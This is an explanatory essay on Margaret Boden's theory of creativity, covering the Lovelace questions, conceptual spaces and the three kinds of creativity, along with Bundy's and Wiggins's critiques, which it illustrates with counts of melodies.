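# Can creativity and unpredictability in machines be defined? Margaret Boden's account and the disputes over it

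## Lovelace's claim and Boden's definition of creativity

The dispute over whether a machine can create anything goes back to 1843, when the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published a translation, with her own notes, of a memoir on the Analytical Engine, a calculating machine designed by Charles Babbage. Nobody ever completed the engine, but its design was essentially that of a digital computer. Punched cards, like those that control the pattern in a Jacquard loom, would determine which operations the engine carried out and in what order.

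In the last of her *Notes by the Translator*, Lovelace wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything", a sentence people still quote to argue that machines cannot be creative. She said the engine could do what people knew how to order it to do, and that it could follow mathematical analysis but not anticipate any new truth. She wanted to guard against exaggerated ideas of the machine's powers, but in the same passage she also warned against undervaluing it once the first enthusiasm had worn off.

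The notes as a whole are less dismissive than that one sentence. Lovelace thought the engine might compose elaborate music of any length if someone could express the relations between musical pitches in a suitable form. She also pointed out more than once that people could give the engine a formula without first working it through, as long as they knew the series of operations. She thought people might even invent mathematical laws at whim and so obtain numbers they would not otherwise have thought of, though she considered this little more than an amusement. Her claim was that the engine's orders come from people, not that those people know the results in advance.

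Margaret Boden (1936–2025), a British philosopher and cognitive scientist, took Lovelace's claim as the starting point for an account of creativity that researchers on creative programs still use. Cognitive science combines psychology, philosophy and computing to study the mind. According to the University of Sussex's *Obituary* (2025), Boden studied medicine and philosophy at Cambridge and psychology at Harvard, came to Sussex as a lecturer in philosophy in 1965, and became the founding dean of its school of cognitive and computing studies. She died on 18 July 2025, according to Academia Europaea's page *Margaret Boden*. In a tribute in Leiter Reports' *In Memoriam*, Anna Jordanous traces her own career in computational creativity to a copy of Boden's book that she picked up in an Edinburgh bookshop.

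That book, Boden's *The Creative Mind* (2004), first came out in 1990. The second edition barely changes the main text but adds an epilogue and an introductory overview, *Creativity in a Nutshell* (2004), also available as a separate article. Her summary, *Precis of The Creative Mind* (1994), appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* with commentaries from other researchers and her reply. Her 1995 paper, "Creativity and Unpredictability", discusses the part of the account that concerns prediction.

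### Four questions in place of one

When Boden quotes Lovelace, she inserts "only" in brackets, so that the engine can do only what people know how to order. The insertion is fair, since the surrounding sentences contain the same restriction, but it makes the claim look more like an argument than it was. Boden considers the claim correct and important if it means that a computer does only what its program enables it to do. But she finds it "too quick and too simple" as a proof that computers have nothing to do with creativity on the grounds that all the credit for the engine's music would belong to the engineer.

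Much depends on what "enables" means. Someone who writes down the rules of chess enables every legal game without having to think of any of them. Alan Turing gave a related reply to Lovelace in 1950, saying that machines often took him by surprise. Boden replies that the slogan treats four separate questions as one, and she named them the Lovelace questions.

| | Lovelace question | Kind | Boden's answer |
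| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Can ideas from computing help us understand how human creativity is possible? | scientific | yes |
| 2 | Could a computer, now or in the future, appear to be creative? | scientific | yes |
| 3 | Could a computer appear to recognise creativity? | scientific | yes |
| 4 | Could a computer really be creative, however impressive its performance? | philosophical | probably no |

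The first question was the one she cared about. *The Creative Mind* is about people, and she uses programs mostly to state exactly what a mind might be doing when it has a new idea. She answers "yes", but she does not expect computational ideas to make creativity predictable, or even to explain an original idea in every detail after somebody has had it.

On the second question, she claimed in 1990 that some programs arguably appeared creative, but none indisputably did. One of her examples shows how hard it can be to judge whether a program appears creative. In the 1950s Herbert Gelernter wrote a program to prove theorems in Euclid's geometry, including the theorem that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. The usual school proof draws a line from the apex to the base and compares the two halves. Without drawing a line, the program compared triangle ABC with triangle ACB, which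 is the same triangle with its letters in another order. It found that two sides and the angle between them matched, and concluded that the base angles matched too. Pappus of Alexandria had found this proof some six centuries after Euclid, and many people have admired the program for finding it again.

Boden does not join them, because in her view the way Gelernter's program reached its proof was not creative at all. The proof looks identical to Pappus's on paper, but Pappus imagined lifting the triangle, turning it over and setting it down in its own outline, which takes a third dimension that plane geometry does not have. The program handled triangles only as lists of letters and found its proof by brute search. Boden concludes that answering the second question requires looking at the process as well as the product. This is an odd requirement for a question about appearances, and it makes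 the second question less distinct from the fourth than it appears in her list.

The third question is linked to the second because a creator has to tell good ideas from bad ones. Boden cites Salieri in the play *Amadeus*, who is talented enough to recognise Mozart's genius but not to match it. Writing in 1990, long before language models, she thought a computer could in principle discuss a Shakespeare sonnet intelligently, as Turing had imagined, but did not believe that anyone would achieve this in practice.

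The fourth question differs from the others because, for Boden, calling a computer really creative would be partly a moral and political decision to give it the kind of respect people owe one another, and we could not settle that by testing its output. She hesitantly answers "no". In the *Precis* she considers four arguments for that answer, about brains, meaning, consciousness and membership of the human community, and finds all of them open to challenge. She insists that answering "no" here does not affect her answers to the other three questions.

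### New, surprising and valuable

The answers to all four questions depend on how creativity is defined. Boden cites a 1988 count of more than sixty definitions in the psychological literature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023), the definition that psychologists now treat as standard requires a creative product to be both new and valuable. The definition includes value because worthless things can also be new; Kant had already remarked that there can be original nonsense.

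Boden adds a third condition in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, where she describes creativity as an ability to produce things that are "new, surprising and valuable". These may be ideas, such as theories, poems, recipes and jokes, or artefacts, such as steam engines and penny whistles. She prefers to ask how creative something is, and in which ways, rather than whether it is creative.

Her everyday example is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The comparison is new to her, and it is surprising because people seldom think of sleep and knitting together. It is valuable because both are ways of mending something. A scientific example is the physicist's comparison of an atom with the solar system. It combines two familiar things in an unexpected way, and it is valuable because it gives physicists a structure to reason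 with, in which small bodies move round a heavy centre.

Dropping one condition from the definition quickly leads to absurd results. Boden gives the example of the statement that thirty-three blind, purple-spotted giant hedgehogs live in the Tower of London. The statement was very probably new, but nobody would call it a creative achievement.

Value and surprise both depend on somebody's point of view. What people value differs between cultures and changes over time, so Boden says that psychology alone cannot settle what is valuable. People are surprised when something does not fit what they expected. Boden distinguishes three sorts of surprise, which correspond to three kinds of creativity: combining ideas, exploring a style of thought, and transforming one. Newness is also relative to someone, although at first it seems the most purely factual of the three conditions.

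### New to the person, new to the world

Boden's answer distinguishes two kinds of creativity. An idea is P-creative, for "psychological", if it is surprising, valuable and new to the person who has it, even if many others had it earlier. It is H-creative, for "historical", if it is P-creative and nobody else, so far as anyone knows, has had it before. The girl's remark about sleep is only P-creative, since Shakespeare had the idea first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that Newton's discovery of calculus would still have been creative if Leibniz had made it first without Newton's knowledge.

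Historians and prize committees care about H-creativity, but P-creativity is the more basic notion for explaining how minds produce ideas. Boden goes further and says there can be no psychological theory of H-creativity as such. Suppose two chemists reach the same result by the same train of thought, a year apart and without knowing of each other. Only the first chemist's idea is H-creative, and nothing in either chemist's mind explains why, since the difference depends on whether someone else had the idea earlier.

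What later generations know about also depends on accidents, among which Boden lists fire, flood, war, illness, trade and fashion. Gregor Mendel's experiments on heredity lay for decades in an obscure journal. Shakespeare wrote most of his plays for a single company, which had a commercial reason to publish them together. His contemporary Thomas Middleton wrote for many theatres, so nobody had the same reason to collect his plays. Boden argues that a reputation for having been first, or best, rests partly on facts that no theory of the mind could contain, though she does not conclude that Middleton was as good as Shakespeare. A psychological explanation of how people come by P-creative ideas will still cover H-creative ones, since every H-creative idea is also P-creative.

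Boden gives an example to show that people already judge one another this way. In 1934 the young Turing applied for a Fellowship at King's College, Cambridge, with a dissertation that refined a well-known theorem. Another mathematician had already published the main result, but Turing had reached it independently, and King's elected him anyway. In Boden's terms, the college chose him for his capacity for P-creative ideas, hoping that some would turn out to be H-creative.

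Boden's definition leaves open whether someone must recognise an idea's value to count as creative, and this matters more for machines than she allows. When Johannes Kepler first thought of elliptical orbits for the planets, he dismissed the idea as "a cartload of dung", and only later saw its worth. Boden thinks it is defensible to call him creative from the start or only from the later point, and that the choice makes little difference because people who have valuable ideas usually recognise them. But a program can easily produce a valuable idea without recognising it. A machine that prints a million formulas, one of them brilliant, is creative only if the definition does not require recognition.

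### Programs, rules and generative systems

In the *Precis*, where she discusses the deepest sort of novelty, Boden defines P-creativity more strictly, requiring an idea that the person *could not* have had before. This seems paradoxical, since the person did go on to have the idea, and she uses rules to resolve the paradox.

A rule here specifies what may go where or what to do next. A program is a list of rules exact enough for a machine to carry out unaided. The engine's cards would have held programs in this sense. Lovelace noted that the operation cards fixed only the operations, so one set would work for any numbers. "Generative system" is a broader term for any set of rules that determines which structures can be produced, whether or not a machine is running it. Boden's examples include English grammar, the rhyme scheme of the sonnet, tonal harmony, a mathematical equation, the rules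 of chess and a computer program.

A simple grammar shows how such a system works. Filling the pattern article, noun, verb, preposition, article, noun from a dictionary produces "The cat sat on the mat", "A pig flew over the moon" and a vast number of sentences that nobody has ever uttered. Words picked at random from the dictionary will almost never fit the pattern. The linguist Noam Chomsky called language creative because its speakers can make new sentences without end. Boden thinks he chose the wrong word. The sentence about the hedgehogs had never occurred, but it could have occurred at any time, because the rules that produce ordinary English sentences produce that one too, and a computer with the same grammar and vocabulary could have printed it.

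This gives "could not" a definite meaning. An idea is merely new if the rules behind the familiar ideas also allow it, and radically original if they do not. Calling an idea radically original therefore requires having a particular set of rules in mind. Whether a set of rules allows a structure is also a separate question from whether anyone used those rules to reach it. In the isosceles proof, for example, different routes lead to the same written result.

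Lovelace's claim can now be stated more exactly: a program is a generative system, so a computer can produce only what its program allows. If radical originality means getting outside the rules, a machine seems to fail by definition, unless it can change its own rules, which Boden says a few programs do. This raises the questions of whether creativity can be defined so that a machine could meet the definition, and whether the definition should include unpredictability. Many people consider unpredictability the essence of creativity. Boden says it is not enough, because creative thinking depends on constraints, yet she makes surprise one of her three conditions.

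## Conceptual spaces and the three kinds of creativity

Boden's stricter definition of P-creativity uses "could" in what she calls a computational sense. It refers to what a given set of rules can describe or produce, regardless of who applies them, when, or whether anyone ever does.

Questions about this sort of "could" have answers before anyone works them out. Her examples include whether 49 is a square number, whether 3,591,471 is a prime, whether a certain poem is a sonnet, and whether early nineteenth-century chemistry could describe a ring-shaped molecule. (The long number is not a prime. Its digits add up to 30, so it divides by 3, and that was true before anybody wrote it down.)

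Boden's example of mere newness in the *Precis* is a sentence about deckchairs on top of a mountain, three miles from the artificial flowers. The sentence was probably new, but English grammar had always allowed it. Boden objects to Chomsky's use of "creative" because producing another of the endless sentences that grammar allows is not, in general, P-creative.

An idea can also be impossible under one set of rules and ordinary under another. In Euclid's geometry, the angles of a triangle must add up to 180 degrees. Mathematicians later built other geometries by dropping one of Euclid's axioms, and in these, triangles with a different total are ordinary.

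### What a conceptual space is

A conceptual space is the range of possibilities that a style of thinking allows, if we treat the style as a set of rules. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden calls these spaces "structured styles of thought". Her examples include ways of writing poetry, schools of painting, theories in chemistry, fashions in clothes and plain English cooking. People usually learn these styles from their own culture and sometimes borrow them from another, but no single person starts them.

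Conceptual spaces differ in size. Noughts and crosses is so small that people have already made every possible move countless times. Chess is also finite, but the number of possible moves is astronomically large. Chemists have identified every possible molecule of certain types, while Boden thinks nobody will ever exhaust the possibilities of the limerick.

She compares a conceptual space to the countryside on a road map. A driver who keeps to the motorways may turn off one day and find a village that was always on the map but that the driver had never noticed. She explains her deepest kind of creativity through a limit of the comparison, which is that people can change the maps in their heads, whereas drivers cannot move the roads. Some changes leave the map much as it was, like adding a roof extension to every cottage in the village, while others are more like re-routing the motorway.

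The rules of a style are seldom written down, and many people who follow them could not state them. An architectural historian once called the principle that unifies Frank Lloyd Wright's Prairie Houses "occult", yet researchers have since written programs that design such houses. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a chemist who turned to the study of the mind, did something similar for expressive piano playing, using two pieces by Chopin. Boden reports his finding that a crescendo has to grow exponentially, a rule pianists had been following without knowing it. If the loudness rises at a steady rate, it sounds like somebody turning up the volume on a radio.

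In *Conceptual Spaces and Creative Minds*, a review of the second edition of Boden's book, Dartnall (2005) complains that her new introduction leaves readers "pretty much in the dark" about what a conceptual space is. From the rest of the book, he infers that it is the set of structures that a generative system produces. He objects that generative systems, as he understands them, build things out of basic elements, as a grammar builds sentences out of words. *Hamlet* does consist of words and Verdi's *Requiem* of notes, but saying so explains nothing about either. A potter shaping clay does not assemble elements, and neither does someone drawing a face. The curve of a cheekbone is a property of the cheekbone, and the artist has no stock of such curves to choose from.

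The part about clay and faces seems answerable. Boden counts a mathematical equation as a generative system, and an equation can describe endless smooth curves without building them from separate parts. A potter's style could be a set of limits on how thick, wide or curved a pot may be.

The point about *Hamlet* is harder to answer. Boden replied that plots and music are complex structures which need exploration and transformation, but Dartnall asked what the elements and rules of those spaces were and found no answer in the book. Without the rules, nobody can check whether they made a given plot impossible. Boden admits in the *Precis* that her talk of conceptual spaces is largely metaphorical until someone states the rules exactly. The idea is therefore precise for chess and tonal harmony but much less so for tragedy.

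### Three kinds of creativity and three kinds of surprise

Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as in poetic images, collages and analogies. The surprise is statistical, and Boden compares it to an outsider winning the Derby at 100 to 1. One of her examples is a cartoon of Ken Livingstone, then Mayor of London, with the crest and tail of a newt. Mayors and newts are seldom associated, but the combination made sense to the many Londoners who knew that Livingstone was fond of newts. Boden insists that the combined ideas have some link of this kind. Shaking ideas together like marbles in a bag produces many unlikely pairs, and people keep only those they can make some sense of.

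Exploratory creativity means finding something new that the rules of an existing space already allow. The result surprises people because they had not realised that a style they thought they knew had room for it. A street artist who discovers that her way of sketching can catch the hint of a smile has explored her style without changing it. Boden says in *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) that the vast majority of what even the most original professional artists and scientists do is exploration. Mozart spent most of his time exploring spaces he had opened up in rare moments of transformation, and so did Crick and Watson, who worked out the structure of DNA.

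Transformational creativity changes the rules, so that people can have ideas the old rules made impossible. The surprise is astonishment that anyone could have thought of such a thing, and it can turn into hostility. Boden mentions Ignaz Semmelweis, whose contemporaries reviled him for saying that doctors could prevent childbed fever by washing their hands.

Combining and exploring can be hard to tell apart, because a grammar also combines things. Boden distinguishes them by their rules. Exploring uses generative rules, which define a style. Everything they produce belongs to that style, just as every string of words that English syntax produces is grammatical. Combining uses associative rules, which link ideas through likeness, sound or shared memories, and the results need not belong to any style. People have to learn the sonnet form, but she thinks human memory makes associations naturally.

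Before Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity, she distinguished two, which she calls improbabilist and impossibilist in the *Precis*. Improbabilist creativity produces unlikely combinations of familiar ideas. Impossibilist creativity covers mapping, exploring and transforming conceptual spaces. She calls it impossibilist because it can yield ideas that could not have arisen before.

Exploration fits badly under the name "impossibilist". Somebody who explores a space finds what its rules already allow, so by Boden's own strict definition the find is merely new, like the sentence about the deckchairs. Her *Creativity and artificial intelligence* (1998) describes three types of creativity. Improbabilist creativity is now called combinational, with little else changed. Impossibilist creativity is divided into exploratory and transformational, though Boden still considers these two more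 like each other than either is like combination. Only transformation is now supposed to produce ideas that were impossible before.

### Scrooge, benzene and the home key

Boden's example of exploration is Dickens's description of Scrooge as "a squeezing, wrenching, grasping, scraping, clutching, covetous old sinner", which puts seven adjectives before one noun. This had always been possible in English, since more adjectives can always be added before a noun, but few readers would have thought of it.

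Dickens's phrase about Scrooge is as grammatical as the deckchairs sentence and follows equally ordinary rules. But readers can learn something general about English from Dickens's phrase that they can't from the deckchairs sentence, namely that the language allows long runs of adjectives and that a writer can do something with them. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden rates an exploratory idea more highly if it is an example of an unexpected general type or if it leads to other ideas in the same space, and the Scrooge phrase meets both criteria.

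Friedrich von Kekulé's work on benzene is Boden's favourite example of transformation. Kekulé had assumed that all organic molecules are built on strings of carbon atoms, but a string was inconsistent with the number of bonds that benzene's atoms form. By his own account, he was dozing by the fire, picturing atoms twisting like snakes, when one snake seized its own tail. He woke suspecting, correctly, that the benzene molecule was a ring.

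Boden tries to explain how Kekulé could have had this thought. She assumes that he already associated snakes with molecules, that he had some grasp of the difference between open and closed curves, and that he used a rule of thumb she calls "consider the negative", which means reversing a constraint. A string is an open curve because it has ends, and reversing that gives a closed curve, or ring. The snake caught his attention because people expect a snake to be open. A child's hoop would not have done so, since people expect a hoop to be closed. Two snakes twined together would not have helped him either, although she suggests that they might have caught Francis Crick's attention a century later. Closing a string also changes which atoms are neighbours, and any chemist knew that a molecule's behaviour depends partly on that, so Kekulé had reason to take the picture seriously.

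She says that independent psychological evidence supports each of her three assumptions, but the reconstruction shows only that Kekulé could have reached the ring this way, not that he did. It also relies on his own story about the fire. The example shows the kinds of creativity working together, since an association between snakes and molecules helped to change the rules. Chemists then returned to exploration and spent many years on aromatic chemistry, the new field that the ring had opened.

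Boden's musical example is the change from tonal to atonal music, which took centuries. In tonal harmony, the system behind most Western music from the Renaissance to the end of the nineteenth century, each piece begins and ends in a home key. Early composers stayed in that key and kept reminding listeners of it with fragments of scales and chords. Later composers modulated, or moved to another key during the piece, at first perhaps only once and only between closely related keys. They modulated more boldly and more often until, by the late nineteenth century, a single bar might contain several modulations. By then, listeners could identify the home key only from the beginning and end of the piece. Arnold Schoenberg proposed dropping the home key because it no longer constrained the music in between, and the result was atonal music.

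Each new modulation before Schoenberg was a small adjustment that made it easier to see what the home key still did and what it no longer did. Schoenberg used another general method, dropping a constraint. Mathematicians had done the same with Euclid's fifth axiom, about parallel lines, when they developed non-Euclidean geometry. Boden remarks that changing a rule is in effect cheating, and she counts Pappus as an example, since he lifted his triangle out of the plane in which Euclid's geometry is supposed to stay.

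### Counting what was impossible

In a much simpler musical space, we can count the melodies that a change of rules adds. Suppose a melody has eight notes, each of which must come from the seven notes of the C major scale (the white keys of a piano). Notes may repeat, and rhythm and octave do not matter. There are seven choices for each of the eight places, so the space contains 7^8 = 5,764,801 melodies.

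If the composer can use all twelve notes, including the black keys, the space grows to 12^8 = 429,981,696 melodies. The original melodies make up about 1.3% of these. The other 424,216,895, or about 98.7%, contain at least one black key and were impossible under the old rule.

The example also shows the difference between the improbable and the impossible. A program that strikes white keys at random will produce any particular white-key melody about once in 5.8 million attempts, so the melody is improbable but should eventually appear. A melody with an F sharp is impossible for this program because F sharp is a black key.

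The number of melodies a change adds is a poor guide to how deep the change is. If the composer adds only F sharp to the seven white notes, the space grows to 8^8 = 16,777,216 melodies, and about 66% of them are new, although most musicians would consider one extra note a minor adjustment. If the composer keeps to the white keys but writes nine notes instead of eight, the old rule excluded all 40,353,607 possible melodies, yet a nine-note melody would astonish nobody.

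Boden accepts that any change of rule, however trivial, makes something possible that was not possible before, so she says there is no clear-cut line between exploring and transforming. She recommends counting superficial changes, which she calls tweaks, as part of exploration, because even the average Sunday painter makes them. She judges a change by how fundamental the altered rule is to the style. The home key had governed how a whole piece was put together, so giving it up changed far more than one extra note would.

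This is sensible, but it means that "impossible under the old rules", which was meant to mark off the deepest kind of creativity, now covers tweaks as well. Somebody still has to judge which impossible ideas are important. In *Creativity and artificial intelligence*, Boden says that the line becomes clearer when the space is better defined. But the space of eight-note melodies is about as well defined as a space can be, and one still needs to know something about music to say which changes are tweaks.

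### Why creativity needs constraints

Boden holds that constraints make creativity possible, and that throwing them all away would destroy the capacity for creative thinking. Her case rests partly on the definition of creativity. If anything may follow anything else, no idea is impossible, so none can be surprising in the deepest way. She thinks chance can help only against a background of constraints, and that on its own it can produce no more than curiosities.

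People can appreciate a new style only if they can see how it relates to an old one, which may take them some time. If a transformation goes too far, Boden says, they will find the results unintelligible and very likely reject them.

This helps to explain why Schoenberg, after dropping one constraint, proposed others, such as using all twelve notes of the chromatic scale. An eight-note melody is too short for that, but a rule in the same spirit would forbid repeating a note. It leaves 12 choices for the first place, 11 for the second and so on down to 5 for the eighth, which makes 19,958,400 melodies, fewer than 5% of those that twelve notes allow without the rule. None of these melodies was possible on the white keys, because seven notes cannot fill eight places without a repeat, so the composer's new space lies entirely outside the old one.

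Boden compares two programs that make pictures. Both start with a rule for drawing an image, make random changes to the rule, and show the results to a person, who chooses which image to develop next. Karl Sims's program can rewrite the whole rule, for instance by placing one mathematical function inside another. Its images are often beautiful, and some bear no visible relation to the image they came from. William Latham, a professional artist, let his program change only the numbers in the rule, so each new image clearly belongs to the same family as the last.

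Sims's pictures are more astonishing, but Boden suggests that Latham's program is arguably more relevant to artistic creativity. Latham had an idea of the forms he wanted, and random changes at the deepest level would have kept destroying what he was working on. She thinks that if he had allowed such changes, he would have wanted to pick one and explore it properly before making another. Tonal composers treated the home key in much the same way.

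### The one-armed man

Boden uses children's drawings to show that being able to follow a rule is not enough to change it, because changing a rule also requires some way of accessing it. Four-year-olds can draw a man, but they cannot draw a "funny" man with one arm, and they find it very hard even to copy a picture of a man with two heads. Ten-year-olds can draw such figures by distorting, repeating, leaving out or mixing parts. Children acquire these abilities in a regular sequence. Distorting an arm comes first, drawing an additional arm comes next, and giving the man wings instead of arms comes much later.

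Boden takes her explanation from the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith. At first, a young child can use the knowledge of how to draw a man only by drawing him in the usual way, much as a beginner can play a tune only from the start. Later the child forms a description of the skill, in which the arms appear as separate items, and can then change that description. Karmiloff-Smith calls this representational redescription. In computing terms, part of a procedure becomes data that other procedures can work on.

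Boden finds the same limitation in a version of AARON that made line drawings of acrobats. The painter Harold Cohen had been developing AARON since the late 1960s. The program could draw an acrobat with one arm hidden behind another acrobat, but not an acrobat who had only one arm. The fact that people have two arms was spread through its instructions for drawing people. It had no separate entry, such as "number of arms: 2", that a simple rule for varying numbers could have changed to 1 or 6.

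Boden concludes that the program could not vary what it did because, in a clear sense, it did not know what it was doing. This is stronger than the example requires, since a program with the missing entry could draw one-armed acrobats without knowing anything about people. Sims's program altered its drawing rules at random, which was possible because the rules were stored as code that other code could edit. Boden counts such code among the descriptions that make transformation possible, so her condition for changing a rule is access to it, which is much easier to give a machine than understanding. But the instruction that turns a 2 into a 1 is also a rule the program follows, which is why some critics hold that transformation is only exploration at a higher level.

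## Whether changing the rules differs from following them

Alan Bundy, an artificial intelligence researcher at the University of Edinburgh, made this objection in *What is the difference between real creativity and mere novelty?* (1994), one of the commentaries published with Boden's *Precis*. He agrees with Boden that computational ideas can explain creativity, but he disagrees that an idea is merely new whenever existing rules could have generated it. He gives one example of work that stays within a fixed space yet seems creative, and another of a rule change that seems trivial.

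### A theorem prover and a deleted axiom

Larry Wos and his colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory settled open conjectures in mathematics with theorem provers, programs that derive consequences from axioms. Their programs, AURA and later OTTER, relied on a kind of inference called resolution, which derives, for example, "Q or R" from "P or Q" and "not P, or R". The programs searched by brute force with a few simple rules of thumb, and sometimes generated millions of intermediate formulas before they found a proof. Many of the conjectures came from human mathematicians, mostly in areas such as ternary Boolean algebra where people had little feeling for how a proof might go. Some of the proofs appeared in the mathematical literature.

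All these proofs lay within the space that the axioms and the resolution rule define, so by the standard of the *Precis* they are merely new. But people would usually call the proof of an open conjecture creative if a person had found it, especially if other mathematicians had tried and failed. Bundy points out that such human proofs often seem only to combine rules of inference within an existing theory.

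Boden could reply, as she did about Gelernter's geometry program, that we must look at the process and that brute search is not creative. But then the prover and the mathematician differ in how they searched, and neither changed any rules. Her later division into three kinds of creativity handles the example better, since a hard proof inside a theory can count as exploratory. But she still claims that transformation is deeper, and Bundy's other example concerns that claim.

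In mathematics, a group is a set with an operation that combines any two of its elements into an element of the same set. Groups satisfy three axioms: the bracketing of a longer combination makes no difference, one element leaves every other unchanged when combined with it, and each element has an inverse that undoes it. Bundy observes that anyone can delete one of these axioms, or add a random formula as a new one, to get a different theory.

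Deleting an axiom takes no thought, and it can double the space of possible operations. There are 16 possible operations on a set of two elements, and two of them satisfy all three axioms. Four qualify if we delete the axiom about inverses, eight if we also delete the one about the element that changes nothing, and all 16 if we also delete the one about brackets.

Bundy expects most such changes to fail Boden's test of value, because the new theory will have no applications and few interesting theorems. But he thinks some changes count for more than others, even apart from their value. The original axioms for groups were a bigger step than the later changes that produced semigroups, which keep only the associativity axiom. Boden makes a similar distinction between tweaks and transformations.

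### Rules that change rules

Bundy's main argument is that a change of rules can itself be the product of rules. It has five steps:

1. A conceptual space contains whatever some set of rules, which he calls a grammar, can generate.
2. Producing another item from that space is mere novelty.
3. A program can store a grammar as data, which other rules can alter, for instance by deleting an axiom or adding one.
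4. Those other rules also form a grammar, a "metagrammar", which generates grammars.
5. A transformed grammar is therefore just another item from the metagrammar's space, and producing it is mere novelty one level up.

The first two steps come from Boden. She also supplies much of the fourth, since "drop a constraint" and "consider the negative" are the sort of rules a metagrammar would contain. Someone might deny that people have a metagrammar, because nobody has written down the rules that took Kekulé from strings to rings. We could always make up a metagrammar afterwards that includes the ring, but it would explain nothing.

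The fourth step is much harder to deny for a computer program, because any change a program makes to its own rules follows from the program and its input. The result was therefore always possible at some level. This is Lovelace's claim again, and it also applies to people if the human mind is a computational system.

The best reply is Boden's own point that an idea is radically original only relative to a particular set of rules. A ring-shaped molecule is impossible under the rule that all organic molecules are strings, however chemists came to give up that rule. Likewise, moving a rook diagonally is illegal in chess, even if we can describe a larger family of games that includes one allowing it. The fifth step therefore does not show that the idea was possible all along under the old rules. It does show that producing a new set of rules need not be a different kind of process from producing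 a new sentence, though Boden sometimes writes as if it were.

Bundy also concludes that if a program states its grammar as explicit data, other rules can edit it at once, without anything like a child's redescription of how to draw a man. A program loses some of this advantage when it stores its knowledge as procedures, as AARON did with its two-armed acrobats. It loses all of it with "subsymbolic" representations, such as those of neural networks, which contain no separate rules to edit. Bundy thinks it is usually a mistake to pick out one part of an intellectual process as the key, so he does not conclude that real creativity lies in making hidden rules explicit or in inventing metagrammars.

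### Bundy's two repairs

Bundy considers two ways to improve Boden's definition, the first of which is to require complexity. Generating an item from an existing space would count as creative if the space were large and complex and the item came from a little-explored part of it. Dickens's seven adjectives for Scrooge would then count as creative. A matching requirement for rule changes would exclude deleting a single axiom.

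Complexity is too broad a criterion, however. Boden's standard example of mere newness, a sentence about deckchairs on mountains, might well meet it, because English is a vast and complex space and few people have explored the part such sentences come from. A theorem prover that works through millions of formulas might meet it too. Bundy himself calls complexity a rather crude criterion and notes that people may object to the prover because of its brute-force search.

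Bundy's other repair is to require self-reflection, so that generation is creative when the system reasons about how it is generating while it does so. Mathematicians think about what they are doing, choose among known methods of proof and sometimes invent new ones, which their colleagues often admire more than the proof itself. Bundy had tried to reproduce some of this in his work on "proof planning", where a program reasons about the problem and the available methods.

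This does separate the Argonne programs from a thoughtful mathematician. But Bundy says that a proof planner explores a space of methods, so his own argument applies to it too, and reflection is just generation one level up. It is also unclear whether Kekulé would qualify, since by his own account the ring came to him while he was dozing. The definition excludes his case, one of the most famous, unless unconscious reflection counts, and then we need a way to tell when it has happened.

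Bundy suspects that every attempt to define creativity in purely computational terms will fail. He thinks we can explain each creative act computationally, but that creativity is "not a natural computational kind", meaning that no well-defined family of processes corresponds to it. Boden partly agrees, since she denies in the *Precis* that creativity is a natural kind that a single scientific theory could explain. The word can still be useful, as "weed" is to gardeners even though weeds are not a botanical kind. But if creativity is not a natural kind, we should not expect to find a special creative mechanism by inspecting a program.

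### Wiggins's framework

Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, turned Bundy's informal argument into a formal one. Geraint Wiggins, a researcher in computational creativity, thought that Boden had run together two sorts of rule. Some rules determine what belongs to a style, while others determine how a particular person or program looks for things in it. He separates them and adds a third set for judging the results:

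- **U**, the universe, contains every possible concept, including unfinished ones and an empty concept to start from.
- **R** is the set of rules that picks out a conceptual space, C, from U.
- **T** is the set of rules for getting from one concept to another, or in other words a search strategy.
- **E** is the set of rules for evaluating concepts.

The full description of an exploratory system has seven parts. The other three are a language L for writing the rules and two interpreters that apply them. One interpreter uses R or E to score each concept from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counts as "yes". The other uses T to turn an ordered list of concepts the system has reached into the next list. Repeating this step from the empty concept gives every concept the system can reach.

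Boden's account already implies something like U, because an idea outside the current space has to come from somewhere. If the space already contained every possible concept, a transformation could add nothing to it.

For the eight-note melodies, U could be all sequences of the twelve notes, and R could be the rule "eight notes, white keys only", which gives a space of 5,764,801 melodies. Suppose a timid composer's T is to follow each note only with the same note or one of its two neighbours in the scale. There are seven possible first notes and three choices for each of the other seven places, so the composer can reach 7 × 3^7 = 15,309 melodies, or about 0.27% of the space. The composer will never write a melody that jumps from C to F, even though it is in the style.

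The composer could write it after changing T to allow jumps, without changing R. Wiggins calls this T-transformation and distinguishes it from R-transformation, which changes the space itself. He gives the example of an expert organist and a beginner who both harmonise a hymn tune in the style of Bach. They have the same R, but the expert has a much better T. In Wiggins's account, T is an individual's technique, whereas a community largely agrees on R, so a valued change to R changes the rules for everybody.

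### From transforming to exploring

Wiggins then shows that transformation has the same form as exploration. A rule set such as "eight notes, white keys only" is a piece of text in the language L, and the possible texts form a universe of their own. We can search that universe if we have rules about which texts count, how to get from one to the next and which are good. For the melodies, the two searches might look like this:

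| | Searching for melodies | Searching for rule sets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Universe | all sequences of notes | all texts in the rule language |
| R: what counts | eight notes, white keys only | a list of permitted notes, with the length fixed at eight |
| T: how to move | repeat a note or go to its neighbour | add a note to the list or remove one |
| E: what is good | ends with a step of one semitone | allows a new melody that the first E values |

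Each of the twelve notes is either on the permitted list or off it, so there are 2^12 = 4,096 possible lists, and the white-key rule is one of them. Adding F sharp moves the search to a neighbouring list and lets the composer end a melody with F sharp followed by G. The old rule prohibited this ending, but the old standard of value already favours it because it is a step of one semitone. Adding all five black keys takes five such moves. Each move changes the rules for writing melodies, but the search follows the same rules for moving between lists throughout.

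A nine-note melody is outside all 4,096 melody spaces. Reaching it requires changing the rule that fixes the length, and we could describe this change as a search at a third level. Wiggins raises the question of further levels and leaves it for later work.

The extra level changes how a program behaves, even though a program that simply picks from all twelve notes can produce every melody that the two-level search can. Picking at random would produce a white-key melody about once in 75 attempts and would hardly ever produce ten in a row. A two-level program produces them for as long as it keeps the white-key rule, so it can develop a style before changing it. This seems to me a good reason to keep talking about transformation even if each level is only a search.

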